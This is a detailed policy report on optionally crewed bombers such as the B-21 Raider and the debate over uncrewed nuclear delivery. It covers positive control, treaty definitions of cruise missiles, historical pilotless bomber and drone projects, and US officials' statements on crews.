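# Optionally crewed bombers and the debate over uncrewed nuclear delivery

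## The nuclear bomber mission and the work of its crew

An optionally crewed bomber is a long-range military aircraft that can fly with or without people aboard. The most prominent is the B-21 Raider, a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman is building for the US Air Force to carry conventional and nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider* fact sheet, the design will "accommodate manned or unmanned operations". Cook reported in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* (2026) that a test aircraft released its first weapon, a conventional one, in early November 2026, and that the first B-21s should reach Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027.

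The Air Force intends to fly the B-21 with two pilots. Whether such an aircraft should ever carry nuclear weapons without a crew is an open question, and as far as the public record shows, no state operates one that does. Missiles have carried nuclear warheads without crews since the 1950s, so the dispute is about how a bomber differs from a missile and what its crew does.

### Bombers and missiles

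The United States divides its nuclear weapons among three forces, known as the triad: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, submarines armed with ballistic missiles, and bombers armed with bombs and cruise missiles. Cruise missiles are small winged missiles that fly to a target under their own power.

A bomber takes hours to reach another continent, compared with about half an hour for an ICBM, but unlike the missile, it can be recalled at any point before it releases its weapons. Bartman (2024), in *A bomber's point of view*, mentions this among the reasons people regard the air leg as the most flexible part of the nuclear triad. Bombers are also easy to see, so a president can move them to an allied country during a crisis and let an adversary watch. US policy reviews have repeatedly singled out this use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic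 Bombers* (2026). Submarines are unsuited to it because their value lies in staying hidden.

Two terms keep the machinery apart. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, define a launch platform as the submarine, aircraft or ground launcher from which a weapon departs, and a delivery vehicle as the bomb, missile or torpedo that takes the warhead the rest of the way. Nobody expects to get a delivery vehicle back. When a B-52 launches a cruise missile, the B-52 is the launch platform and the missile is the delivery vehicle. (Usage varies: Air Force doctrine lumps ICBMs and aircraft together as "delivery platforms".)

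Nuclear delivery vehicles were automated long ago. Once an ICBM has left its silo, it steers by inertial sensors, supplemented in some types by star sightings, with no further human control. Launch platforms, however, have historically had people in them. Horowitz and his co-authors see an uncrewed platform that comes back as fundamentally different from a missile because commanders can send it on patrol. It can spend hours or days carrying live weapons that no one has yet decided to use.

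### From loading to return

Most details of nuclear planning are secret, but published doctrine, Air Force instructions and crew accounts give the outline. The fullest of these is the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2020). The LeMay Center, the Air Force's doctrine office, released a new edition in August 2025. The 2020 passage on how an order reaches the forces is nearly the same as in the 2015 edition, judging by *USAF, Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, an annotated extract from that edition on the website The President and the Bomb.

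**Planning and loading.** US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations, plans every sortie (one flight by one aircraft) in detail. It does some of this planning years ahead, against known targets, and some during a crisis, against targets that have moved or just been found. The crew studies the plan and carries the material for it aboard in a combat mission folder. Ground crews load the weapons under a two-person rule, so that nobody is ever alone with one, and a coded lock in the weapon prevents arming without authorization. The flight crew then checks the aircraft and its load. People do almost all the work at this stage, helped by lifting gear and self-tests.

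An aircraft on alert stands fuelled and armed with its crew close by, ready to leave within minutes. The crew mostly waits. Silo-based missiles are always ready, but bombers go on alert only when ordered. In 2017, reports suggested that US bombers were returning to round-the-clock alert. Officials explained that the Air Force was preparing in case Strategic Command or US Northern Command ordered it, but that neither had done so, according to The War Zone's *No, the USAF Hasn't Put Its Nuclear Bombers Back on 24/7 Alert*.

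The routine of a long nuclear bomber flight would be similar to that of the conventional B-1 missions over the Middle East that Bartman describes in an account of a weapons officer, Major Chandler Anderson. Anderson's crew began with an intelligence briefing four hours before takeoff and reached the aircraft about an hour before. A crew on alert would have done this preparation beforehand. Anderson's flights usually lasted 12 to 17 hours, and one lasted about 20. The crew took on about 80,000 pounds of fuel at a time from a tanker. An autopilot can hold course and altitude for hours while navigation computers track position. The pilots take off, hold the bomber steady behind the tanker, and deal with weather and faults. They also get tired, and the longest B-2 missions that Horowitz and colleagues cite lasted 40 hours.

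Commanders may want bombers in the air before anyone has decided to attack, because an aircraft on a runway is an easy target. The bombers fly to a holding area and wait. If no valid attack order arrives, the crews return home without needing a message to recall them.

This arrangement is usually called "positive control", but the phrase causes confusion because writers use it in two senses. An older text, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Document 23*, uses it in the bomber sense when it refers to bombers "launched under 'positive control'" as a visible signal of resolve. The broader sense concerns the whole nuclear force. In the 2020 doctrine, "Positive Control" heads the description of how a president's order reaches the forces, and the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* uses the phrase for the assurance that weapons can always be used when ordered. The two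 senses are nearly opposite, since the first concerns turning back and the second concerns carrying out the strike. Here, positive control of bombers always means the turn-back rule.

Only the president can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons. The order passes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the commanders concerned and then to the forces, which receive it as a coded emergency action message. Radios and cryptographic equipment carry the message and protect it from forgery. At this point the crew decides only whether the order is valid and authentic, using procedures in which the Air Force continuously trains and certifies its members. Doctrine leaves even their commanders very little room to alter the plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft and ICBM Nuclear Operations* (2018) states that the president also has sole authority to terminate a nuclear operation, so a crew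 that has received its attack order still has reason to keep listening for further messages.

How a bomber attacks depends on its weapon. The Air Force's nuclear-capable B-52s carry cruise missiles, which they can launch from outside the reach of air defences. The B-2 carries gravity bombs and has to fly through those defences to the target. The B-21 should be able to do either, using the Long Range Stand Off cruise missile, now in development, or the B61-12 bomb.

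A bomber crew has the most to do when flying through defended airspace. In a memo quoted in Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions*, General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, wrote that the skills a B-21 crew would need included flying, matching weapons to targets, electronic warfare, managing the sensors and replanning during combat. Older bombers divide this work among more people. A B-1, for example, has two pilots and two weapons officers. The B-21 divides it between two pilots and the aircraft's own systems. Air Data News' *B-21 automation drives USAF plan to retrain bomber crew officers as pilots* infers from this that the Air Force expects automation to take over many of the weapons officers' tasks. Crews on both conventional and nuclear aircraft have been shrinking in this way for decades.

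**Release and return.** Arming and releasing a nuclear weapon takes deliberate steps, and US safety standards forbid each one without a proper order. Computers calculate the release point. After release, the weapon's own guidance and fuze take over, and the strike can no longer be recalled. The aircraft then returns to its base or, if the base no longer exists, flies to another airfield. The Air Force has practised landing bombers at civilian airfields since 2020. If no order came, the crew has to land with every weapon still aboard, which missile crews never have to do.

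### Remote, preprogrammed and autonomous flight

An aircraft without a crew aboard can be controlled in different ways. In remote piloting, people on the ground or in another aircraft fly it over a radio link. They may control it as closely as a pilot in the cockpit would, but only while the link works. In preprogrammed flight, the aircraft follows a route and instructions that people set before takeoff, so it needs no link. A cruise missile can work this way. In autonomous flight, onboard software responds to events as they arise, for instance by choosing a new route around an unmapped radar.

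In a single sortie, an aircraft might take off under a remote pilot's control, follow a preprogrammed route in transit, and rely on autonomous functions if an enemy jams the radio. One can therefore infer little from the label "uncrewed" about who or what is in control at a given moment.

Horowitz and colleagues also distinguish between supervised autonomy, in which a person watches the system perform a task and can step in, and full autonomy, in which the system works for some period with nobody watching. Most of the systems they discuss follow if-then rules written by people, as airliner autopilots do, and do not use machine learning. These rules work well in the conditions their writers foresaw but often badly in others. Cutting an uncrewed aircraft's radio link would deny an enemy one way to interfere with it, but would also prevent its owners from recalling it.

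People in the firing chain may defer to a machine instead of using their own judgement. Early in the 2003 Iraq war, US Army crews operating Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The operators had the final say over firing in both cases, but they trusted radar systems that had misidentified the targets. Army investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question. A bomber crew that accepts whatever its displays show likewise adds less protection than its presence suggests.

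### Second strike, stability and the always/never problem

Nuclear deterrence between two nuclear-armed states depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither can win by surprise. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the balance is stable only if neither side could destroy the other's means of retaliation in a first strike. In this tradition, strategic stability means that no nuclear state has reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Stability weakens when leaders come to believe that they must use their weapons or lose them.

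Bombers are hard to destroy in a surprise attack when they are in the air, but very exposed on the ground. The Congressional Research Service lists three home bases for the B-52 and B-2 fleets, in Louisiana, North Dakota and Missouri. A handful of missiles could destroy most of the force there unless the crews had enough warning to take off. This is why the United States once kept armed bombers on airborne alert, and why some strategists are drawn to an aircraft that could stay up longer than any crew could.

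Military organizations must *always* be able to launch a nuclear weapon at a moment's notice when a legitimate order arrives, but they must *never* allow a launch by accident or without authority. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this the always/never dilemma and judged it effectively impossible to meet both demands fully. For example, a coded lock that keeps a thief from using a weapon will also stop a loyal crew that has not received the code.

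Positive control of bombers gives priority to preventing an unordered attack, even if an ordered one might fail. US bomber crews were to turn back if they received no attack order, so an enemy who jammed every radio could stop the attack. The state that launches the bombers accepts that risk. The Soviet system known as Perimeter instead made a launch more likely if contact with leaders was lost. Former Soviet officers, whose accounts differ on important points, say that leaders would switch it on in a crisis and its sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the General Staff, it would wait between about 15 minutes and an hour, then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker.

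It is hard to say how well any state meets the "always" half. The United States tests its chain of command from sending a message to releasing a weapon, but the performance figures are classified. The Nautilus Institute's analysis finds that planners calculate the reliability of the weapons and of the communications separately, which leaves the chance that the whole chain would work unknown. An uncrewed bomber would lengthen that chain. Its designers would also have to program the choice between turning back and carrying on, which a crew now makes by following its orders.

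### Three questions that are easily confused

The B-21 appears to be technically capable of flying without a crew. The Air Force lists uncrewed operation among the design's features, and its officials have reportedly said the bomber could fly that way. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Air Force is concentrating on two-pilot operations.

Whether an optionally crewed bomber is allowed to carry nuclear weapons without a crew depends on policy and on nuclear surety, the measures that keep the weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. A government could let a bomber fly uncrewed with conventional bombs and still require two pilots whenever it carries a nuclear weapon. When Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019, the United States had not specified whether the B-21 would ever fly a nuclear mission by remote control, though they thought statements by Air Force officials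 made it very unlikely.

Who decides on nuclear use is a matter of political authority. Removing a bomber's pilots leaves that decision with the president, just as putting warheads on ICBMs did. A state could also automate the decision while keeping crews in its bombers.

Horowitz and colleagues think the separation does not hold in practice. They argue that leaders who send an uncrewed launch platform on patrol have effectively delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to a combination of radio links and onboard automation. That would not be true of every design, since an uncrewed bomber could still require a coded order from the president before releasing a weapon. But without a crew, nobody aboard has physical control of the weapons, and anyone who took over the link or the software would be much closer to having it.

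## Where nuclear cruise missiles end and nuclear-armed drones begin

In 2011, General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked why a bomber should need a crew when a nuclear missile has nobody aboard to keep physical control of its warhead. Cruise missiles strengthen the comparison because they have wings and engines, follow a flight plan, and can take hours to reach the target. If an uncrewed bomber is just a large cruise missile that lands after its mission, the nuclear powers accepted uncrewed nuclear delivery decades ago.

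### What the treaties counted as a cruise missile

The United States and the Soviet Union had to define cruise missiles before they could limit them. They first did so in SALT II, an arms control treaty they signed in 1979 that never entered into force. The treaty defines cruise missiles as "unmanned, self-propelled, guided, weapon-delivery vehicles" that stay up by aerodynamic lift over most of their flight path (Federation of American Scientists copy, 1979). The definition mainly concerned missiles launched from aircraft. It excludes ordinary bombers because they have crews, and ballistic missiles because they coast to their targets after their rockets burn out. It does not exclude an uncrewed armed aircraft that returns to base.

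The negotiators agreed that an unarmed pilotless aircraft was not a cruise missile, provided that its visible design distinguished it from one. Neither side could convert unarmed vehicles into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, or convert such missiles into unarmed vehicles. If either side had ever tested or deployed a type to deliver weapons, every vehicle of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle. These rules classified vehicles by whether they were armed, regardless of whether they came back.

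In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that flies by aerodynamic lift over most of its path (Reagan Library, 1987). The ban covered ground-launched cruise missiles within that range only if they met the definition of a "weapon-delivery vehicle". The drafters dropped the word "guided" and kept the rule that one armed test made every missile of that type count as a weapon-delivery vehicle.

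The MQ-9 Reaper, a US drone that carries missiles and bombs, fits this wording closely. It has an engine, wings and no one aboard, and it takes off from land, delivers weapons and can fly much farther than 500 kilometres. Only the rule for measuring range suggests that the drafters had a one-way trip in mind. Under both treaties, a cruise missile's range is the distance it can cover before its fuel runs out, measured from the point of launch to the "point of impact". A Reaper that completes its mission has no point of impact, but a measurement rule is a weak basis for exempting a whole class of aircraft.

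An uncrewed B-21 would probably have fallen outside the definitions of a cruise missile in both SALT II and the INF Treaty, for reasons unrelated to its lack of a crew. It takes off from a runway, while SALT II's definition mainly covered missiles carried by other aircraft, and its intercontinental range would exceed the INF Treaty's upper limit. SALT II would have classed it as a bomber, a term that covered "airplanes of types initially constructed to be equipped for bombs or missiles" and did not require a crew.

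### Russia's complaint about US drones

Russia argued for years that US armed drones broke the INF Treaty. In its *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019), the Russian Foreign Ministry wrote that heavy combat drones "fully come under the definition" of a ground-launched cruise missile and could perform comparable missions. The ministry dated its complaint to 2001. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said the violation began in 1999, according to the American Society of International Law. The 2001 date fits the aircraft's history better, because the US Air Force first fired a missile from a Predator drone early that year.

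One American reply came from Thomas Moore, a former Senate committee staff member. He argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) that Moscow had not named a particular drone or shown that any of them was a "weapon-delivery vehicle". He was right that the accusation was vague, but his argument was a poor defence of aircraft that had been firing missiles for more than a decade.

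The State Department made a different argument in a December 2017 fact sheet. It named five drones with armed versions, including the Predator and the Reaper, and argued that the treaty did not cover them because "missile" meant a one-way system and these were two-way and reusable. Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) also reports that the department said Russian firms had been developing armed drones themselves.

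Moscow apparently agreed about the difference. TASS's *US refused to add corrections on UCAVs to INF Treaty* reports Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov's account of the talks, given in October 2019. According to Ryabkov, American negotiators told the Russians to stop playing the fool, since everyone knew that a cruise missile had "a one-way ticket" and a drone returned to base. The Russians answered that they understood this and wanted it in writing. They proposed a protocol exempting combat drones because they are recoverable, and Ryabkov says the Americans refused. This is one side's version, given after the treaty had collapsed, when both governments were trying to blame each other. If it is accurate, the two sides largely agreed on how drones differ from cruise missiles but disagreed about whether to put the distinction in writing.

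The United States and Russia never settled whether armed drones counted as cruise missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which ended in August 2019. Russia has since dropped its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

Although the United States treated large drones as aircraft when Russia complained about them, for years it treated them much like missiles when foreign buyers wanted them. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement, also from 1987, to limit the spread of missiles. The United States applied it to certain drones as well, which kept it from selling its most advanced models to many partners, according to the Washington Institute (2025). US officials announced a broad change to this interpretation in September 2025.

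### Pilotless bombers, early missiles and a drone helicopter

Long before these disputes, US engineers had tried several ways of delivering nuclear weapons without a crew. From 1946, the Air Force worked on Project Banshee, which was to turn the B-29 bomber into a long-range nuclear weapon. Two crewed B-29s would follow a pilotless one from up to 275 kilometres away and steer it by radio. The pilotless bomber would then release its bomb in the ordinary way. According to *Missile Scrapbook*, an online listing of minor US missile projects, engineers tested some of the guidance equipment on crewed aircraft, but no B-29 in the project flew without people aboard. The Air Force gave the work low priority and stopped it in 1950.

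**Brass Ring.** The idea soon came back because Air Force planners doubted that a crew could drop a hydrogen bomb and get far enough away to survive. Rawnsley's *America Almost Had a Nuclear-Armed Drone Bomber ... in the 1950s* draws on a declassified Air Force history to describe the requirement they drew up in late 1949. The system had to carry a 10,000-pound bomb 4,000 nautical miles and detonate it within two miles of the aim point. The Air Force wanted it ready in two and a half years. The planners did not expect any missile to meet that deadline, so they chose to convert the B-47, a new jet bomber.

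Planners considered three ways of getting the pilotless B-47 to its target. A ground station could control an automatic flight the whole way, a crew could take off, set the course and bail out over friendly territory, or a second, crewed B-47 could steer it by radio. The bail-out plan had a precedent in Operation Aphrodite, a Second World War attempt to crash explosive-filled bombers into German targets. Joseph Kennedy Jr., the future president's brother, died in that operation when his aircraft blew up before he could bail out.

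At the end of its flight, the B-47 would either dive into the target with the bomb aboard or drop the bomb and destroy itself later. No version of the plan called for the aircraft to return. In treaty terms, Brass Ring was a cruise missile converted from a bomber.

The project had trouble with navigation because equipment that could guide an aircraft for 4,000 miles barely existed. An enemy could also jam the radio link from the controlling aircraft, though the engineers hoped a directional antenna would counter this. By June 1951, Los Alamos scientists were telling the Air Force to expect a 50,000-pound bomb, five times the original figure. The B-47 could carry it 4,000 miles only by refuelling in flight, which, according to *Missile Scrapbook*, would have required a crew for the early part of the trip.

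The Air Force cancelled Brass Ring in early 1953 because scientists had concluded, after the Operation Ivy nuclear tests of 1952, that a crewed bomber could get clear before the explosion. Parachutes would slow the bomb's fall, and bombs were getting smaller. Colonel T.S. Jeffrey, the Air Force's director of strategic combat systems, described the project as "operationally unfeasible, undependable and unproven". *Missile Scrapbook* states that no unmanned version of the B-47 was built for the project, although other accounts describe test flights in 1952 of a B-47 fitted with remote controls. Because the Air Force had removed the crew to save their lives, Brass Ring is weak evidence of whether a state would choose an uncrewed bomber that could return to base.

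Two purpose-built cruise missiles, the Snark and the Regulus, entered service. The Snark grew out of studies that the Army Air Forces commissioned in 1946. It had intercontinental range, steered partly by the stars, and was notoriously unreliable. One launched from Florida in 1956 went astray and turned up in Brazil decades later. The only Snark squadron, in Maine, became fully operational in early 1961. President Kennedy ordered the Snark's retirement within weeks because ballistic missiles could do the same job faster and were much harder to stop.

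The Navy's Regulus had a shorter range and went to sea on ships and submarines from the mid-1950s. A submarine had to surface to launch it, which left the boat exposed. The Navy withdrew it in 1964 in favour of the Polaris ballistic missile, which submarines could fire from under water. Regulus's builders gave some test and training missiles landing gear so that they could be reused, while the armed version was meant for a single flight.

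The nearest thing to a nuclear-armed drone in American service was a small helicopter, the QH-50 Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter, or DASH. The Navy was bringing old destroyers back to hunt Soviet submarines, and their decks had no room for a full-size helicopter. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it wanted an aircraft that could carry two torpedoes or one nuclear depth bomb. The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation, which gives the manufacturer's account, says the Navy hired Gyrodyne in April 1958 to adapt a one-man helicopter for the task. The drone was to fly from a destroyer at any hour, in swells of up to 20 feet and in weather that would keep a crewed helicopter on deck.

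An officer at a console beside the flight deck handled takeoff and landing, and another in the ship's combat information centre guided the drone to its target. According to Vice, the drone had a range of about 35 miles and could fly for about two hours. It had no sensors, so the ship had to find the submarine. After releasing its weapon, the drone was supposed to return.

By some estimates, the Navy lost more than 400 of the roughly 750 DASH drones that Gyrodyne built. The losses were only part of the reason the programme ended. According to *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH*, hurried development caused faults in the drones, and poorly trained operators used them badly. Many of the destroyers also never received the long-range sonar they needed to determine where to send the drone. Production stopped in 1969, and the Navy cancelled the programme in 1970.

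None of these accounts describes a DASH flying with a live nuclear weapon, but the Navy had adopted an uncrewed, recoverable aircraft that could carry one. DASH is therefore a limited exception to the rule that launch platforms have had people in them. It could not fly far or loiter for long, and operators sent it out only when they already had a target.

### The air-launched cruise missile and its successor

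The air-launched cruise missile was the uncrewed nuclear aircraft that lasted. The US version, the AGM-86B, dates from the late Cold War. By then the B-52 was too vulnerable to fly over Soviet air defences, so its crew would launch the missiles from far away, in large enough numbers to overwhelm the defenders. The crew still flies the long approach, and the missile flies the last and most dangerous part alone.

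Its replacement is the AGM-181, the Long Range Stand Off missile or LRSO. In *LRSO*, updated in January 2016, Kristensen reported plans to buy 1,000 to 1,100 of them, compared with the 575 older missiles then in stock. He estimated the range at 2,500 to 3,000 kilometres and thought the new bomber, now called the B-21, would probably carry 16 in its bomb bay. The missile is to carry the W80-4, a new version of an existing warhead. It was still in development in 2026, and in the mid-2020s the Air Force planned to make a production decision in 2027.

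At the speed of an airliner, a missile with that range would carry a nuclear warhead for about three hours with nobody aboard. Few people find this shocking. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official, called for the LRSO's cancellation in October 2015. They argued that US conventional strength had made it unnecessary. Kristensen agreed, and added that a stealthy missile suited to surprise attack was destabilizing. In his account of the dispute, nobody objects that the missile has no crew. The president orders the strike and the bomber's crew authenticates the order before the missile is launched.

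### Five tests

Five tests separate these machines better than the treaty wording does.

- **Return:** Do its owners expect to land it and use it again?
- **Patrol:** Can it fly with a live weapon before anyone has ordered a strike?
- **Recall:** Can its owners call it off between takeoff and the attack?
- **Retargeting:** Can they send it to a different target in flight?
- **Release:** Does it drop or launch a separate weapon, or is the whole machine the weapon?

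The table applies them to typical examples. A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles until it finds or receives a target, then dives into it. Those in service carry conventional explosives. The details of the B-21's uncrewed mode are secret, so its row shows what such an aircraft could be built to do.

| | Return | Patrol | Recall | Retargeting | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
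| Ballistic missile | No | No | No | Only before launch | Yes: the warhead separates from the rocket |
| Nuclear cruise missile | No | No | No, so far as is publicly known | Only before launch, so far as is publicly known | Usually no |
| Loitering munition | Usually no; some types can land if unused | Yes, for minutes or hours | Often, while the radio link works | Often, while the link works | No |
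| Uncrewed B-21 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by radio or by programming it to turn back | Yes, by radio | Yes |
| Crewed B-21 | Yes | Yes | Yes; the crew also turns back if no attack order comes | Yes, by an order to the crew | Yes |

Whether a vehicle releases its weapon is a poor test of whether it is a drone. Nobody would call a ballistic missile, the Snark or Brass Ring a drone in the modern sense, but ballistic missiles release their warheads, and the Snark's nose section was to break away with the warhead near the target. Whether Brass Ring would have released its bomb depended on the delivery method the Air Force chose.

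Recall and retargeting depend more on a weapon's electronics than on whether it is a missile or a drone. The US Navy's later conventional Tomahawks can receive a new target in flight, so engineers could presumably build a nuclear cruise missile that does the same. They may have good reason not to, since someone else might also be able to send it commands. Horowitz and colleagues raise this problem in discussing Poseidon, Russia's nuclear torpedo. A recall link would help leaders trying to end a war while the torpedo was still on its way, but the link could fail or let in a hacker.

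The remaining tests are whether the machine returns and whether it patrols. US officials relied on return in the INF dispute, and it separates the two kinds of machine clearly, but it describes only the end of the flight. The DASH drone shows how little that may matter. When all went well, DASH came back from short trips to targets the ship had already chosen, so in use it was closer to a reusable torpedo launcher than to a bomber on alert.

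The two B-21 rows have the same result on every test. Without a crew, the B-21 is still a bomber rather than a missile, but recalling it depends on a radio and software.

### Patrol, and a missile that waits

Horowitz and his co-authors distinguish drones from missiles by whether they patrol, because a patrol takes place before leaders have decided to attack. A missile's owners launch it after making that decision, so the largest choice has been made before the weapon leaves their physical control. An uncrewed aircraft that malfunctions on patrol could cause an attack that no leader chose, or lose a nuclear weapon in peacetime. A missile that malfunctions after launch can also do terrible harm, for instance by hitting the wrong country, but it does so in a nuclear war that somebody has already started.

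Horowitz and his colleagues apply the argument to "recoverable" platforms, but it is unclear how much recoverability matters to it. Suppose a state in a crisis launched a nuclear cruise missile, had it circle over the ocean, and planned to send the strike order by radio. Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile might in principle stay up long enough for this. Such a weapon is a delivery vehicle by their definition, because nobody expects it back. They note the difficulty in a footnote, which cites a 2019 speech by US official Christopher Ford. If a delivery vehicle can loiter before it has permission to strike, they write, its launch does not necessarily mean an attack is coming.

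The waiting missile has every feature that worries them about a drone on patrol. It is armed before the decision, its owners control it through a radio link and onboard software, and nobody is aboard to disconnect anything. Patrol therefore creates the problem of control, whether or not the machine can land.

The ability to land also makes a drone seem less dangerous than a missile for each hour it spends waiting for orders. If no order to strike comes, an aircraft can return to base with its weapons. A missile that cannot land has to ditch, destroy itself or come down under a parachute, and in each case a nuclear warhead ends up in the sea or on the ground. Leaders would also have to choose between striking and throwing the missile away before its fuel ran out, and they would want to avoid that pressure in a crisis.

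But a government would also be reluctant to launch such a missile except in an emergency, whereas it could fly recoverable drones every week. Over the years, the drones would carry live weapons without a crew for far more hours. Because a drone can return, each flight is safer, but many more flights are likely. Which effect is larger depends on how the state would use the aircraft, and there is no record from which to judge.

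This report uses *nuclear-armed drone* to mean an uncrewed, recoverable aircraft that carries nuclear weapons and can patrol before any order to strike. A nuclear-armed missile that can patrol while awaiting an order is excluded only because it cannot return.

Patrol can be the dividing line even though missiles in silos also wait for orders with nobody beside them, because an aircraft on patrol is moving while it waits. A Minuteman missile sits armed in its silo for years, while the officers who would launch it work in an underground control centre miles away. Buried cables connect them to the missile, guards can drive out to it, and a fault that shuts down its electronics leaves it in the ground. An uncrewed aircraft with the same fault would still be moving, possibly over another country, and would have to come down somewhere.

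## What the B-21's requirements and Air Force leaders say about crews

The US government required the B-21 to be able to carry nuclear weapons and to fly without a crew. No public document settles whether the bomber may do both on the same flight. Air Force leaders have commented on the question since 2010, mostly at conferences and meetings with reporters, and later accounts often make their remarks sound firmer than they were.

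### Two requirements in one airframe

The B-21 grew out of a cancelled project, the Next-Generation Bomber. FlightGlobal reported that the Air Force wanted a crew in that aircraft to make decisions and adapt as a battle changed. Around 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the Pentagon was also considering an uncrewed version. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he cancelled the project in 2009 because its planned capabilities had become "exquisite", meaning too costly to buy in useful numbers.

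On January 6, 2011, in *Statement on department budget and efficiencies*, Gates (2011) announced a replacement, a "nuclear-capable penetrating bomber" that would "have the option of being piloted remotely". The bomber took up one paragraph of a long speech that was mostly about cutting overheads. Gates said the designers should use proven technology so that the aircraft could be delivered on time and in quantity, but he did not explain why anyone would want to fly it from the ground. Later documents used the broader term "unmanned operations", which could also include preprogrammed or autonomous flight.

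The best public evidence of the formal requirement is a Defense Department Inspector General audit dated September 8, 2015. Reporters obtained a heavily censored copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and The War Zone's *Document Confirms B-21 To Be Delivered Optionally Manned And Nuclear Capable* transcribes the readable lines. One requirement was that the bomber be "capable of manned and unmanned operations". A directive from the defense secretary, released with the audit, uses the same phrase.

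Other readable lines require the aircraft to have, from the start, all the hardware and software needed to load, carry, pre-arm and release the B61-12 nuclear bomb. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2013, Congress had also required the bomber to be able to carry nuclear weapons at initial operating capability, when a first unit is ready to use the aircraft. The Air Force had to certify it to employ them no later than two years after that. Nothing readable connects the nuclear requirement with the uncrewed one, though the censored passages might.

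Gertler (2015), in *Air Force Bomber Contract Awarded*, a briefing for Congress, reported that the first aircraft were expected to have crews. Nuclear qualification would come about two years after initial operating capability, and uncrewed flight might become possible "several years" after initial operating capability. On that schedule, the Air Force would probably certify the crewed B-21 for nuclear weapons before an uncrewed version existed.

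The uncrewed option may well have had nothing to do with the nuclear mission. *Birthing the Bomber*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Michael Donley, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in January 2011 that the service would build in a nuclear capability but would not assume an early nuclear role. He later told reporters that this was the first bomber of its class built for conventional long-range strike, and the magazine reported that the nuclear mission was not driving its requirements. If planners wanted uncrewed flight for conventional missions, the possibility of an uncrewed nuclear B-21 is a side effect of buying one aircraft for both roles.

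The current U.S. Air Force fact sheet mentions nuclear capability and the uncrewed option in the same sentence, which the service was already using about two weeks before it unveiled the aircraft (U.S. Air Force, 2022). The sentence is a list of features, though a hurried reader could take it for a promise of uncrewed nuclear flight. It also uses the verb "accommodate", which commits the Air Force to little because a design can leave room for equipment that nobody has installed. *US to unveil high-tech B-21 stealth bomber* (AFP, 2022) describes the aircraft more strongly, as "designed to be able to fly without a crew on board".

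The requirement has probably not changed, because changing it is deliberately difficult. Garamone's *Welsh* reports that General Mark Welsh, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said in November 2013 that any change had to go through him. That rule was still in force when the Air Force unveiled the bomber in 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported then that every chief of staff who had overseen the programme said he had not changed its goals.

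### What officials have said about nuclear missions

In 2010, Lieutenant General David Deptula, then in charge of Air Force intelligence and surveillance, told a Washington event sponsored by Aviation Week that technology might allow an uncrewed nuclear bomber, but that the Air Force had to apply common sense: "We could do it, [but] why would you?" Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that he had "dispelled any thought" of such an aircraft. In the remarks it quoted, however, he questioned the idea without stating a rule against it, and he conceded that it was feasible.

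In 2011, Cartwright took the opposite side, telling defence reporters in Washington that nobody had shown him "anything that requires a person in the airplane", even for the nuclear mission. As vice chairman, he was the country's second-ranking military officer, and he had earlier led Strategic Command. He said he could not remember "the last time I manned an ICBM or SLBM or a cruise missile" (an SLBM is a submarine-launched ballistic missile). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he acknowledged a reputation as a "bomber hater" and said he was "throwing the gauntlet down" so that the Air Force would have to prove its case. He did not announce a plan to fly nuclear weapons without crews.

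Lieutenant General James Kowalski led Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs, in the early 2010s. He told reporters at an Air Force Association conference in Maryland that he had seen no good argument for "any significant advantage to that platform being unmanned" in a global strike mission. He asked whether the Air Force trusted its simulations and artificial intelligence enough to expect "a half-a-billion-dollar airplane that consistently comes back to a US base". Yet Air & Space Forces Magazine also quotes him as saying he was "not particularly vested either way".

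At a Defense Writers Group breakfast in April 2013, Donley said it was "likely that we'll start the bomber programme as a manned programme" and that he thought the uncrewed option "will be protected". FlightGlobal left out the "likely" and reported that the first aircraft would have crews. In the quoted remarks, Donley was speaking about the aircraft in general and made no exception for nuclear weapons.

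The Air Force came closest to a written position in *RPA Vector*, a planning document dated February 17, 2014, which sets out what the service hoped to do with remotely piloted aircraft until 2038. *RPA Vector* mentions "potential unmanned versions of long-range strike platforms", but warns that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even then the Air Force might not consider it for uncrewed aircraft. The objection is partly technical, so later safeguards could weaken it, but the Air Force could still refuse the mission.

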